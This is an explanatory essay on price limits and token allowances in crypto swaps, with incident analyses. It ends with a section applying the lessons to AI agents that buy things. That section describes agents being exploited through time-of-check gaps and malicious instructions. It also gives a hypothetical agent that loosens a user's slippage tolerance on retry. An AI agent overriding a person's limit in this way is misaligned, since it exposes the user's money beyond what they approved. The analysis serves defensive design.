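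The paper rates an unused allowance as high risk whenever the holder has any of the token. The rule is cautious because the danger also depends on which contract has the allowance. An unlimited allowance for a simple router that has worked safely for years is less dangerous than a small one for an unknown contract written to steal tokens.

### Keeping allowances away from solvers

CoW Protocol's settlement contract lets solvers call almost any other contract to find liquidity. If traders gave their allowances to the settlement contract, a dishonest solver could make it call `transferFrom` and take their tokens. According to CoW Protocol's *GPv2VaultRelayer*, traders instead give the allowance to a separate relayer contract, which solvers can't call directly and which can send tokens only to the settlement contract.

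The allowance has to last until a solver settles the order. In a blog post on CoW Protocol, the developer 0xsoftboi describes a contract that granted the allowance, placed an order and set the allowance back to zero, all in one transaction. The solver came minutes later and would have been unable to collect the tokens, so 0xsoftboi uses a standing allowance instead. A trader can avoid leaving an allowance open by granting only the amount in the order, but then needs a new allowance for every trade.

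UniswapX ties the permission more closely to the trade by using Permit2, a contract that Uniswap released in 2022. The trader grants Permit2 one ordinary allowance for each token, usually unlimited. Permit2 then enforces narrower permissions for other contracts. For example, it can give a router an allowance of up to 100 X that expires after 30 days, even if the router hasn't used the full amount.

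For a single trade, the trader can instead sign a permission that works only once. It specifies the token, the maximum amount, the contract that may collect the tokens, a deadline and a number called a nonce. When a contract uses the signature, Permit2 marks the nonce as used and rejects any attempt to use it again.

The same signature can also cover the order itself. According to Uniswap, the signature permits the transfer only if the amounts match the falling-price curve. In the earlier example, a solver who fills the order at 12:00:24 can take the 1 WETH only by delivering at least 2,500 USDC. Permit2 checks the signature, and UniswapX's contract checks the payment. The solver can't use the permission for a different order or reuse it after the trade.

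However, the trader's original allowance to Permit2 remains, so a fake website could request a Permit2 signature that lets a thief take the trader's whole balance. Signing requires no network fee and may look harmless, so these narrower permissions protect only traders who know what they are signing.

### The jaredfromsubway.eth loss

On 20 June 2026, the sandwich bot jaredfromsubway.eth lost about $7.5 million through token allowances it had granted during profitable trades. Seven weeks earlier, it had attacked Buterin's swap.

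The bot normally sends its tokens directly to a pool, which requires no allowance. According to BlockSec's *~$18M Lost* (2026), these trades instead went through wrappers, contracts that take in one token and issue another to represent it. The bot gave a wrapper an allowance and then called the wrapper's `wrapTo` function, which was supposed to collect the tokens with `transferFrom` and so use up the allowance.

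The attacker had created the wrappers. CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis* (2026) reports 131 fake tokens that imitated wrapped versions of well-known ones. The attacker also set up pools with prices that made trading these tokens look profitable. In the first trade, the bot put in about 0.0074 WETH and got back 0.0086. The wrapper collected its tokens as expected and left no allowance.

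About 20 hours later, the attacker began switching the wrappers to a second mode just before the bot's trades, paying builders to put the switch in the same block. In this mode, `wrapTo` didn't collect the tokens, but the last step of the trade still paid the bot a small profit. The bot didn't check whether the wrapper had used the allowance or cancel any unused amount.

Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey* (2026) counted 423 allowances in 42 transactions, growing from about 0.007 to 92.16 WETH each. The attacker then used the remaining allowances in a single transaction to take 1,474.58 WETH, 2.87 million USDC and 2.04 million USDT. The WETH taken is about equal to sixteen allowances of 92.16 WETH.

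Accounts differ on the timing and the size of the loss. Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* says the bot took the bait over 97 blocks, while BlockSec says the unused allowances built up over about 600. The first switch came 268 blocks, or 54 minutes, before the theft, according to the block numbers in CertiK's account. BlockSec gives the total loss as $15 million, based on a claim made in the bot's name, but its own count of the tokens taken is $7.5 million. The Block reports that the claim probably came from an impersonator.

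A stricter price limit wouldn't have prevented the loss. In one of the early trades Blockaid describes, the bot put in about 0.602 WETH and got back 0.603, a profit of 0.00112 WETH. This trade would have met a minimum output set to rule out a loss. But if the wrapper didn't use an allowance of 0.602 WETH, that allowance would expose more than 500 times the profit.

Limiting each allowance wasn't enough either, because the bot granted allowances to many contracts and the unused ones added up. For each token, the attacker could take the sum of the unused allowances, up to the bot's whole balance. The total at risk could therefore keep growing even when each trade passed its own test.

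BlockSec recommends checking after every trade that the other contract has used the allowance, and cancelling anything left. If the bot had done this within the same transaction, the attacker could have taken the tokens only during the trade. A final check of the bot's balance would then have reverted the whole trade, including the theft. An expiry time would have been weaker protection, because even if an allowance lasts only one block, another transaction can use it right after the trade.

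## When the quote itself is bad

A minimum output limits how far the result can fall below the quote, but it doesn't test whether the quote was fair. Suppose a trader's software routes the same 10 X to a pool holding 10 X and 10 Y instead of the one holding 100 X and 100 Y. The small pool pays 4.992 Y, so that becomes the quote, and a 0.5% tolerance sets the minimum at 4.968 Y. The router enforces this minimum and the swap passes, even though the larger pool would have paid 9.066 Y.

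The effective tolerance is 45.2% relative to the fair output of 9.066 Y, and it would be 44.9% even if the trader had set a tolerance of zero. A shorter deadline doesn't help, because the quote was bad from the start.

### The swap of 12 March 2026

On 12 March 2026, a trader swapped $50.4 million of the dollar token USDT for about $36,000 of AAVE. The USDT was on deposit with the lending system Aave, and the trader wanted to hold the deposit in Aave's own token, AAVE. Aave's website offers such swaps and passes them to CoW Swap, where solvers compete to fill signed orders.

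Three solvers returned quotes, according to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026). The best quote was for AAVE worth $5–6 million, a loss of about 90%. But CoW Protocol verifies quotes before using them, and an outdated setting made it reject any route that needed more than 12 million units of gas. The only quote that passed was for about 329 AAVE.

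The order's limit was calculated from that quote. In *50 million USDT exchanged for 35,000 USD AAVE*, Ehsan1579 (2026) found a signed minimum of 324.95 AAVE, 1.21% below 328.93. Grabina (2026), an engineer at Aave, explained on the day of the swap that Aave's software had suggested the 1.21% tolerance based on the two tokens' volatility and the order's size. Grabina gave the original quote as less than 140 AAVE, but a 1.21% tolerance on 140 AAVE would have produced a minimum of about 138, so the order must have been based on the quote of about 329.

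The website displayed the warning "High price impact (99.9%)" and a box for accepting a possible loss of the entire value. The trader ticked the box on a phone and signed.

The order then went to auction. A solver CoW Protocol calls Solver E won two auctions with a much better route but never submitted either transaction, then stopped bidding. Solver B won the next auction by default, although its bids had got worse each time, according to Live Bitcoin News' *CoW Protocol Breaks Down $50M Aave v3 Trade Disaster*. At 18:21 UTC, the trader received 327.24 AAVE, which the settlement contract accepted because it was above the signed minimum.

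Grabina pointed out that the trader even received a surplus of 0.7% over the signed minimum. The result was still 0.5% below the quote. Neither percentage matters much here, because the whole tolerance was worth only around $440 at the market price of about $110 per AAVE. At that price, $50.4 million would have bought about 458,000 AAVE, and the signed minimum guaranteed 0.07% of that.

### What the pool could pay

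The winning solver first sold the USDT for 17,957.81 WETH in a large Uniswap v3 pool. It then sold all the WETH to a SushiSwap pool that held only 17.65 WETH and 331.63 AAVE. With SushiSwap's 0.3% fee, the constant product formula gives an output of

331.63 × 0.997 × 17,957.81 / (17.65 + 0.997 × 17,957.81)

or about 331.31 AAVE, which matches the amount in Ehsan1579's trace. The trader received 327.24 of these, and about four stayed in CoW Protocol's settlement contract.

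The pool couldn't have paid more than its 331.63 AAVE for any amount of WETH. The same formula shows how little most of the trader's money bought:

| WETH sold to the pool | Share of the trader's WETH | AAVE received |
|---|---|---|
| 17.96 | 0.1% | 166.98 |
| 179.58 | 1% | 301.87 |
| 1,795.78 | 10% | 328.39 |
| 17,957.81 | 100% | 331.31 |

The first 1% of the WETH would have bought 302 AAVE. The other 99% bought about 29 more.

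The trader seems to have lost about a quarter of the money in the larger pool, before any of it reached the small one, though accounts disagree on this. Ehsan1579 calls the first trade normal, at about 2,808 USDT per WETH. But *A $50M DEX Swap With a $36K Outcome*, from Coin Metrics, values the WETH from that trade at $38.2 million, and Inabinet, in *Aave Releases $50M Swap Loss Post Mortem, Announces Changes*, puts it at about $37 million. The small pool's reserves support the lower values. They implied a price of 0.053 WETH per AAVE, so if AAVE was worth $110, WETH was worth about $2,070.

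### Who profited afterwards

The swap left the SushiSwap pool with 17,975 WETH and a third of one AAVE, so anyone with some AAVE to sell could take out most of the WETH. In the next transaction, a bot sold 128.57 AAVE, worth about $14,000, and according to Ehsan1579 took out about 17,930 WETH. The formula gives the same amount. The bot paid 13,088 ETH to the block builder, Titan Builder, and kept 4,824 ETH.

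Estimates of the total gains vary. The Block cites an analysis by Arkham Intelligence, a blockchain data firm, estimating that Titan gained about $34 million and one bot $9.9 million. DL News' *A crypto user accidentally swapped $50m for $37,000* estimates at least $35 million for Titan and around $13 million for all the bots together.

Coin Metrics calls the bot's trades a sandwich attack but also reports that they all took place in a single transaction, which can't come both before and after the victim's. Ehsan1579 also found that nobody had touched the SushiSwap pool earlier in the block. Rekt's *Price Impact Kills* therefore calls the trade a back-run, which fits the evidence better. CoW Protocol suspected that the privately submitted transaction had leaked into the public mempool, but a leak would have affected only who collected the money, and the trader would have received 327 AAVE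 either way.

### Aave's explanation and CoW Protocol's

Two days after the swap, Aave and CoW Protocol each published a report on it. Aave said the main cause was "the routing of a large trade through a market with poor liquidity", as quoted by yyctrader in *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss*. Aave also stressed that the trader had accepted the warning. According to ChainCatcher's *Aave releases post-event analysis of the $50 million loss from buying AAVE* (2026), Aave held that the loss came from confirming the quote, not from price changes during execution.

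Aave is right that this was price impact, not slippage, but that doesn't explain why its website offered the trader such a quote.

In its report, cited in *The MEV Letter* as *POST MORTEM: AUSDT→ AAAVE Trade Incident*, CoW Protocol describes a chain of failures: the outdated gas limit excluded better quotes, Solver E didn't deliver, and the auction could not detect that a solver kept winning without settling. CoW Protocol also calls a confirmation checkbox "a blunt instrument when the stakes reach $50M".

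The two explanations cover different parts of the loss. Even with the best quote, the trader would have lost about $45 million, because the order was far too large to fill at once. The failures that CoW Protocol describes account for at most the remaining $5–6 million.

The gas limit may also have mattered less than it seems. The best rejected route needed about 20 million units of gas, more than Ethereum allows in one transaction, so it would have failed anyway. If Solver E's route had the same problem, that would explain why its transactions never appeared. This is only a guess, and CoW Protocol was still investigating when it published its report.

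Yet the rejected quote could have protected the trader even if nobody could deliver it. With AAVE at $110, a quote worth $5 million and a tolerance of 1.21% would have set the minimum at about 44,900 AAVE. The final offer of 327 AAVE would have been far below that, so the order would have expired unfilled and the trader would have kept the USDT. Because the verification step discarded this unrealistically good quote, a much worse one set the limit.

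Ehsan1579 puts most of the blame on the software. CoW Protocol's published code accepted a quote as reasonable if its output and gas cost were both above zero. A later check compared the order with the quote, so an order built on a terrible quote would pass easily. Aave's website also asked for quotes without including some of the steps the order would later execute, so the quote wasn't for exactly the same transaction.

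After the swap, the researcher argued that Aave's website had made it look safer than the order it sent. "The user owns none of this failure," the researcher said in a statement quoted by DL News. A second article by the researcher claims that the website showed an optimistic quote and then posted a materially different order. This is hard to believe, at least for the final screen, because the warning showed a price impact of 99.9%, which is inconsistent with an optimistic quote.

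### A second limit based on a reference price

A test of the quote needs a reference price, taken from a source that doesn't depend on the quote. If q is the quote, r the output at the reference price and h the largest acceptable loss, the software refuses the swap when

q < (1 − h)r

For the March order, r was about 458,000 AAVE. With h at 25%, the smallest acceptable quote would have been about 344,000 AAVE, more than a thousand times the 329 AAVE quoted.

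Aave announced such a limit after the swap. According to BeInCrypto's *Aave Targets Swap Safety With New Feature After $50 Million Incident*, Aave Shield blocks any swap with a price impact above 25% unless the user turns the feature off in the settings.

In March, Aave's website already had all the information Shield needs. It had calculated that the trader would lose 99.9%, but the trader could dismiss the result by ticking a box. Shield blocks the swap when it gets the same result, unless the user has changed a setting.

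The website may have had a similar limit before. Aave replaced its earlier swap system in December 2025, and Marc Zeller, who founded a group involved in Aave's governance, said the old one had a hard limit of about 30% slippage. Rekt reports this as a lost protection. The limit would have stopped the March swap only if it applied to the loss of value. If it capped the slippage tolerance, the order would have passed, because its tolerance was 1.21%. Another service, LlamaSwap, blocked the same trade when the founder of its parent company, DefiLlama, tried it afterwards.

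Cosmos builds a stricter limit into its routing service for developers. By default, the service returns an error if the price impact is above 10% or if the output is worth over 10% less than the input in dollars. It also rejects the swap if it can't calculate either figure. Developers can turn these errors into warnings with the `allow_unsafe` setting.

The two tests catch different problems. If a pool's price is already far from the market price, a small swap has little price impact but still loses money, and only the dollar comparison detects this. The price impact test is useful when one of the tokens has no reliable dollar price. However, Cosmos describes the price impact test in two ways that can give different results. Its explanation refers to how far the swap moves the pool's price, while its error message refers to the price the trader gets. Selling 10 X into the pool of 100 X and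 100 Y moves the pool's price by 21%, so the swap would fail under the first description. If the outside price is one for one, the trader loses 9.3%, so the same swap would pass under the second.

Shield protects only people who swap through Aave's website. But an application can also write the second limit into the order by signing the larger of two minimums:

minimum output = the larger of (1 − s)q and (1 − h)r

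Here s is the slippage tolerance. When the quote is fair, the first minimum is usually larger and works as before. When the quote is terrible, the second minimum applies instead. In March, the order would have required 344,000 AAVE. No solver could have delivered that, and CoW Protocol's contract would have enforced the limit without looking up a reference price.

On a $50.4 million order, a 25% limit still permits a loss of $12.6 million, close to what the trader seems to have lost in the first pool alone. A dollar limit alongside the percentage would stop such an order much earlier.

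### When the reference is wrong

A reference price can also be wrong. Two days before the swap, Aave's lending system used a faulty price for wstETH, a token that represents ETH locked up to earn rewards. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* reports that an automated update made the price about 2.85% too low and led to forced sales of about $26.6 million. The sales affected 34 accounts. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) explains that the update combined an exchange rate with a mismatched timestamp.

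An error of this size would hardly affect a loose limit on swaps but would ruin a tight one. The table shows what happens if the reference output r is 2.85% too low or too high:

| Largest acceptable loss (h) | r is 2.85% too low | r is 2.85% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | accepts real losses of up to 27.1% | blocks real losses above 22.9% |
| 1% | accepts real losses of up to 3.8% | blocks every swap at a fair price |

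The reference limit therefore works best as a loose check for gross errors, and the tolerance as a tighter limit on movement after the quote. After the wstETH error, Aave's service providers also added a check on the reference itself. According to another *Post-Mortem* on Aave's forum, this check blocks updates that would push the rate below a reasonable expectation.

Someone may also distort the reference price deliberately. In the thin SushiSwap pool, one AAVE cost 0.053 WETH before the March swap, and the next one would have cost about 55,000 WETH immediately afterwards. If software had taken its reference price from that pool then, almost any price for AAVE would have looked acceptable. A price averaged over time or across several large markets is harder to manipulate but slower to reflect a real change.

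That delay can block fair sales in a crash. Suppose a dollar token falls to 70 cents while the reference price is still one dollar. A sale at 70 cents is fair but looks like a 30% loss, so a 25% limit blocks it. The holder may then be stuck with the token as it falls to 40 cents. According to Rekt, CoW Protocol made a similar argument after the March swap, saying that blocking trades removes choices that matter when a market crashes or a dollar token loses its peg.

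Some tokens, such as newly launched ones traded in small pools, have no reliable reference price, and their buyers may knowingly accept a price impact of 30%. Cosmos's rule of refusing a swap when it has too little information is a sensible default, but these buyers need a way to override it.

### Warnings and overrides

A trader who often swaps in thin markets gets used to overriding warnings. By Ehsan1579's reading of the code, Aave's website asked for the same kind of tick at any loss above 20%, so the box for losing a fifth of the money worked much like the box for losing nearly all of it. (Live Bitcoin News instead says that orders with a price impact above 30% needed several confirmations.)

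DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson* suggests that the warning should have shown the trader, in dollars, that about $50 million would become about $35,000. It also discusses making people type a phrase to confirm large trades. CoW Protocol and Aave have considered a mandatory waiting period for exceptionally large orders, which would give the trader time to look again or ask someone else.

These are reasonable ideas, but the March swap can't show which would have worked. The trader hadn't contacted either team when they published their reports, so nobody knew whether the trader had misread the warning, ignored it or thought it was a mistake.

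Nikita Ovchinnik, who runs the solver Barter, told DL News that a website handling such an order should guide the trader towards a suitable way to carry it out. Coin Metrics recommends splitting large orders across time and across exchanges. Splitting this one into 100 quick trades in the same SushiSwap pool would have achieved little, because the first would have taken 91% of the AAVE. The trader would have had to buy gradually across several markets, giving sellers time to bring in more AAVE.

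Turning off a protection in a settings menu takes more effort than ticking a box and is less likely to happen by accident. But if the setting stays off, a trader who disables it to buy a small amount of a new token will also be unprotected on their next large swap. A single-order override that specified the amounts, such as 50.4 million USDT for at least 325 AAVE, would leave the protection on for every other order.

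## AI agents that act on quotes that change

A person asks an AI agent to book a flight. The agent is a program in which a language model decides which websites and software tools to use. It finds a $412 fare, and the person agrees to pay it. By the time the agent books, the fare may have risen to $438, or $412 may no longer include a suitcase. As in a swap, the price or terms can change between approval and purchase.

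The router rejects any swap that breaks the signed limit, no matter what software prepared it. But an ordinary checkout page has no field for the most a buyer will pay. Unless someone adds one, the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, and the agent has to enforce it on its own purchases.

### Research on the gap between check and use

Acting on an outdated quote is an example of what computer security calls a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A program checks something, assumes it will stay true, and acts after it has changed. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied this flaw in agents built on language models.

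They started with the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle simulated bank accounts, chat messages, travel bookings and office files. They removed tasks about malicious instructions hidden in the data, and tasks that take only one tool call, since the flaw needs both a check and a later use. They went through the correct steps for each of the remaining 66 tasks and judged 56 vulnerable, because an early step reads something that a later step assumes is unchanged.

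They then tested three defences with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

- Software rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, probably because the tasks were so explicit that they left the agent little choice of tools.
- A monitor watches for risky pairs of tool calls and halts the agent when one comes up. GPT-4o had labelled the pairs from the tools' descriptions. On the plans the agent actually made, the monitor caught 14% of the vulnerable cases, or one in seven.
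- A fused tool carries out both steps in one call, so the model doesn't stop to reason between them. With all three defences on, the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

Together, the defences reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans (83% of the tasks), and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the 12% counts only the vulnerabilities the monitor found, since 14% of the 55 plans is also about eight tasks. If so, the 12% and the 8% both leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

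The experiments count risky sequences and time the gaps in them, but they don't measure how often an attacker could exploit a gap or separate bookings and payments from other tasks. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (July 2026) lists only one other paper on the flaw. That paper tested ten open-source browser agents and found the problem common and exploitable, because a page can change between the agent's plan and its action.

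When a person has to approve the purchase, shortening the gap between tool calls does little about ordinary price changes. Suppose a fare changes once an hour on average, at random. The chance of a change within 1.77 seconds is about 0.05%, but within ten minutes, which a person might well take to answer, it is about 15%. (An attacker who can trigger the change on seeing the agent's first request doesn't depend on chance, and for that attacker 0.08 seconds may be enough.)

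A single tool that both reads the fare and books it would also pay whatever the fare was, unless the call included the limit. The prompt that Lilienthal and Hong used for rewriting requests includes an instruction to confirm the current state immediately before acting. That instruction has the same weakness, because rereading the fare helps only if the agent compares it with the amount the person approved.

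### Limits in Uniswap's tools for agents

An agent that trades on Uniswap gets the router's checks automatically. The contract enforces the minimum output, but the agent itself may have set that minimum.

Uniswap publishes "skills", written instructions that teach an agent to do a particular job. They give the agent very different amounts of freedom. The swap-planner skill only prepares a link to the ordinary Uniswap interface with the terms filled in, so the person sees a new quote and signs there. Uniswap also lists skills for building bots that make recurring purchases, maintain an index of tokens or copy another account's trades.

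The skill for adding swaps to an application requires the agent to get the user's explicit approval before any transaction that moves tokens or costs a network fee. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *swap-integration* (2026), an outside security audit, says that the skill "enforces" this policy and rates it safe. But the policy is text that the model reads, so if the agent misreads it or follows a malicious instruction instead, nothing in the skill would stop the transaction. The wallet might stop it if it asks for its own confirmation.

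Base's *Uniswap Plugin*, a guide for agents that swap through Base's wallet tools, bases its warnings on the slippage tolerance. The agent may go ahead at up to 1%, but between 1% and 5% it must mention the figure and ask the user to confirm. Above 5%, it must warn that the swap is a likely target for a sandwich attack, and above 20%, the user has to confirm the exact number again. These thresholds don't depend on the size of the swap, so the agent can risk $1,000 on a $100,000 swap without any warning but needs explicit confirmation to risk $6 on a $100 swap.

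If the user hasn't named a tolerance, Base tells the agent to use Uniswap's automatic one. This is sensible advice, and it matters a good deal because many traders keep whatever default they get. Uniswap's service can't make up for an agent that ignores this advice, because it requires an explicit setting but can't detect whether a person or the agent chose it.

In Base's design, the agent gets a finished transaction from Uniswap's service and passes it to the wallet, which returns a link for the user's final approval. The agent can't change the minimum after the user signs, but the quote behind that minimum gets older until the user approves the transaction.

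Retries are a more serious problem. When a quote request fails, Uniswap Labs advises developers to change something, such as the type of exchange, the swap size or the slippage limit, and try again. This is ordinary troubleshooting for a developer, but an agent that follows the same advice may loosen a limit that a person chose.

Suppose an agent requests a UniswapX quote for a $200 swap on Ethereum, with a tolerance of 0.5%. The service returns no quotes because UniswapX orders on Ethereum must be worth at least 300 USDC. Uniswap calls such minimums the most common reason for failed UniswapX requests. The agent wrongly assumes the tolerance is too low, raises it to 5% and fails again. It then switches to ordinary pools, keeping the 5% tolerance, and succeeds. The higher tolerance didn't fix the failure, but it let the swap lose up to $10 instead of $1.

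Bots that make recurring purchases can't rely on a fixed minimum. A person who spends $100 a week on ETH when it costs $2,500 might set a minimum just under 0.04 ETH. If the price doubles, $100 buys only 0.02 ETH and every purchase fails. If the price halves, $100 should buy 0.08 ETH, and an attacker could take half of that. The minimum has to follow a reference price, and the person is safe only if the bot can't choose or alter that reference.

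### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records the limits on an agent's purchases in signed documents that other companies check. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls these documents mandates, and a purchase needs two. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, which covers what the agent buys. The credential provider, which supplies the card or other means of payment, checks the payment mandate, as does the payment network if it takes part.

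If the person is present, they see the final checkout and sign both mandates for exactly that purchase. If the agent will buy something later, the person signs open mandates, which contain limits. Once the agent finds a suitable purchase, it adds and signs closed mandates, which state the exact items and amount. The companies receive and compare both kinds.

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. The screen where the person reads and signs the limits must not use a language model. The merchant and the credential provider may use language models elsewhere, but they must check mandates with deterministic code. If a check fails, the company that ran it returns a signed receipt with an error.

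AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the limits a person can set, including a maximum amount, a total budget for repeated purchases, and lists of acceptable items and merchants. In its sample purchase, the person allows up to $200 for a pair of shoes and the agent buys them for $199. The open mandates expire after an hour, though the protocol recommends the shortest time that lets the agent finish its task.

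These are the main limits in the two sets of tools:

| Limit | Who sets it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum output of a swap | the user or the agent, by choosing a tolerance | the exchange's contract |
| Warnings at higher tolerances | the author of the plugin | the agent |
| A question to the user before each transaction | the author of the skill | the agent |
| Highest amount, budget and payees | the user, by signing an open payment mandate | the credential provider and any network |
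| Items and merchants | the user, by signing an open checkout mandate | the merchant |
| No second attempt until the first has failed | the authors of the protocol | the agent |

AP2's rule about second attempts is weaker than its other limits because it relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 is otherwise designed not to trust the agent. An agent could use one open mandate for several purchases, so the rule forbids it to attempt another purchase until it has a receipt showing that the previous one failed. A credential provider could enforce this by recording which open mandates it has honoured, much as Permit2 marks a nonce as used. The provider needs a similar record anyway to enforce a budget.

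Mistakes with units could also undo a limit, as they could with Uniswap's maximum prices for each pool. AP2 defines the highest amount as a whole number of cents, but its example uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. A limit of $425 should be written as 42500, but a developer who followed the example would write 425.00, which a strict checker would reject or read as $4.25. A checker that used dollars would read 42500 as permission to spend $42,500.

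### A fare quoted at $412

Suppose the $412 fare includes one suitcase. The person approves the flight at up to $425 for the next ten minutes and lets the agent book it. In AP2, the open payment mandate would contain a maximum amount of 42500 cents and an expiry time 600 seconds after signing. The open checkout mandate would name the airline and the fare.

| What happens | Offer to the agent | Result | Compared with the quote |
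|---|---|---|---|
| Small rise | $419 after three minutes | the purchase goes through | $7 more |
| Large rise | $438 after three minutes | the purchase fails | no ticket and no charge |
| Late attempt | $412 after twelve minutes | the purchase fails | no ticket and no charge |
| Changed baggage rule | $412 after three minutes, with a suitcase now $35 extra | the purchase goes through | $35 more for the same trip |
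| Seller who can read the limit | $425 after three minutes | the purchase goes through | $13 more |

As in a swap, the small rise goes through and the large one doesn't. At $438, the credential provider finds that the amount is above the limit and doesn't release a means of payment. The merchant or the credential provider can also return an error called `unresolved_constraint`, which brings the person back to approve the final terms. This is useful for a buyer who would rather pay $438 than miss the flight.

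The late attempt fails even though the fare hasn't changed. By then, the person may have booked something else, or the going price may have dropped. If the same seat now costs $380 elsewhere, a seller allowed to charge up to $425 could take $45 above the going price instead of $13.

A purchase can also expire halfway through. The credential provider might approve the payment just before the deadline, and the airline might reject the checkout just after it. This does no harm if the payment is valid only for that checkout, which AP2 requires the merchant's payment processor to verify.

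The baggage rule can change without breaking any limit the person set. Flying with a suitcase now costs $447, $22 above the maximum, but the fare itself is still $412. AP2 defines only two kinds of checkout limit, on merchants and on items, and it matches items by identification number. The check therefore catches the change only if the airline uses different numbers for fares with and without a bag. In the sample purchase of shoes, the merchant's signed checkout includes 30-day returns, but a final sale would have met the same limits.

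A person who is present for the purchase gets better protection because the mandate they sign contains a hash of the checkout, a short code that changes if anything in the checkout changes. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, the checkout mandate must include the full checkout with the merchant's signature. If the airline drops the suitcase after the person has signed, the hashes no longer match. In the agent's unattended purchase, the same signatures prove what the airline sold, but not that the person would have wanted it.

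AP2 makes it harder for the seller to read the limit. The $425 limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the credential provider, while the airline receives the checkout mandate. The airline also has to sign the price before it receives either mandate. But AP2 allows one company to play several roles. An airline that is its own credential provider receives the open payment mandate and can read the limit. It could then reject the purchase at $412, offer a new checkout at $425 and expect the agent to accept.

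### What carries over from swaps

Neither Lilienthal and Hong nor AP2 compares an agent's purchases with swaps, so applying lessons from one to the other is an inference. But AP2 has several of the same features, which suggests that they aren't specific to blockchains.

The person has to set the limit as a fixed amount when approving the purchase. Suppose the person instead tells the agent to pay no more than 3% above the current fare. At $412, this allows $424.36. If the agent looks up the fare again when booking and finds $438, the rule allows $451.14. The booking would go through at any price because the limit is recalculated from the new fare. A minimum calculated during a swap never stops a bad trade for the same reason.

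An expiry works much the same way for an agent's purchase as for a swap, except that a purchase may involve several clocks. The party that takes the money should check the expiry against its own clock. AP2 also limits the payment's execution date, but the checker compares that limit with a date in the closed mandate, which the agent prepares. The limit therefore restricts the date the agent requests and can't replace the expiry.

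The seller or the payment provider should compare the price with the limit in the same step that completes the purchase. For the fare, a booking function could take the flight, the highest price and the expiry time, and either issue a ticket within those terms or do nothing. If the agent checks the fare and then sends an ordinary booking request, the fare can change between the two steps, however fast the agent is.

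When a purchase involves several companies, they can't complete it in one step the way a router completes a swap. AP2 gets a similar result by tying the approval and the payment to the hash of the same checkout. The credential provider approves $419 for that checkout, and the payment processor must verify that the payment belongs to it. The airline can still change its fares between the two checks, but it can't use the payment for a different booking.

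A firm price from the seller would remove much of the problem. Nobody promises to honour the quote in a swap, but in AP2 the merchant signs the cart to signal that it will fulfil the order. If the airline holds $412 for ten minutes, the person can approve exactly $412 and needs no tolerance. The airline then bears the risk of a price change and gives the buyer a free option, like the one a trader gives away with a pending swap. It may charge for the hold or keep it short. It may also back out, since the merchant compares the mandate with the current state of the cart before taking payment.

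Failing without side effects is harder for a trip than for a single ticket. A revert undoes every step of a swap, but an agent that books a non-refundable hotel for $600 and then finds the flight too expensive at $438 can't undo the hotel booking. The best it can do is hold or book the refundable parts first and make the irreversible payment last. The person's limit should also cover the whole trip, because separate limits on each part don't determine what the agent should do when only one part succeeds.

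A reference price matters at least as much for purchases, because the agent usually supplies the quote that the person approves. If the agent finds the same flight for $2,140 on a dishonest website and asks permission to spend up to $2,200, a perfectly enforced limit won't help, just as it didn't in the March 2026 swap. None of the limits that AP2 defines compares the amount with an outside price, though developers can add others.

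Such a rule could set the highest payment at

the smaller of the approved amount and (1 + h)r

where r is the reference price and h the largest acceptable markup. If other sellers charge about $415 and h is 25%, the agent can't pay more than $519, whatever the person approved. As with swaps, the reference has to be independent of the quote, so the agent shouldn't be able to choose it freely.

The last practice that carries over is hiding the limit or making the seller compete. A seller who knows the limit is $425 has no reason to charge less, as in a sandwich attack. The limit is hard to hide when the agent that knows it also negotiates with the seller, since a language model may reveal it when asked. Competition works even if the limit is public. If another seller offers the same flight with the same baggage for $415, and the agent can choose either, the first seller has to come close to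 that price.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Tokens of the same kind are interchangeable, so one number can describe the whole result of a swap. An airfare also comes with a baggage rule, a seat, a refund policy and perhaps a six-hour layover, so a price limit alone doesn't cover everything the buyer approved. The most direct remedy is to let only the price vary and require every other term to match what the person saw. Many purchases would then fail over trivial changes, such as a reworded privacy notice, so somebody has to decide which terms matter.

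AP2 lets developers define new limits if they specify the data and the exact method of checking. A rule that the fare must include one suitcase of at least 23 kg would be easy to check. A rule that the flight must be "comfortable" would be harder because it requires judgment, and a language model could judge wrongly or be manipulated. For such qualities, it is probably better to show the person the final offer.

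Purchases can also be harder to undo than swaps. Neither the router nor the pool will reverse a completed swap, but the trader can usually swap back, at the cost of fees and any change in price. Someone with a non-refundable ticket can't sell it back at close to the same price, and no trade can undo a sent email. An agent therefore needs tighter limits on actions like these, or a final confirmation before taking them.

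Unlike swaps, card payments have a dispute process. AP2's signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence, though AP2 leaves the handling of disputes to others. These records would help a buyer whose agent paid $438 against a limit of $425, but they would do little for one who paid exactly $425 to a seller who had read the limit, because every document would show that the buyer had authorized the charge.

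Retries can multiply the amount at risk even when each attempt respects the limit. If the connection drops while the agent is booking the flight, the agent may not know whether the airline issued a ticket. If it tries twice more and all three bookings succeed, the person has paid up to $1,275 for one seat. The separate permissions add up, as the leftover allowances of the jaredfromsubway.eth bot did. On Ethereum, a counter in each account prevents the same signed swap from executing twice. A purchase needs a similar safeguard, such as a booking number that the seller accepts only once.

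Repeated attempts can also reveal a hidden limit. A seller might open at $450 and lower the price by $5 each time the payment fails. If the sixth offer, $425, succeeds, the seller has learned the limit to within $5 because the agent kept retrying. Allowing only one or two attempts per seller makes this harder, as does going to a competitor after the first failure.

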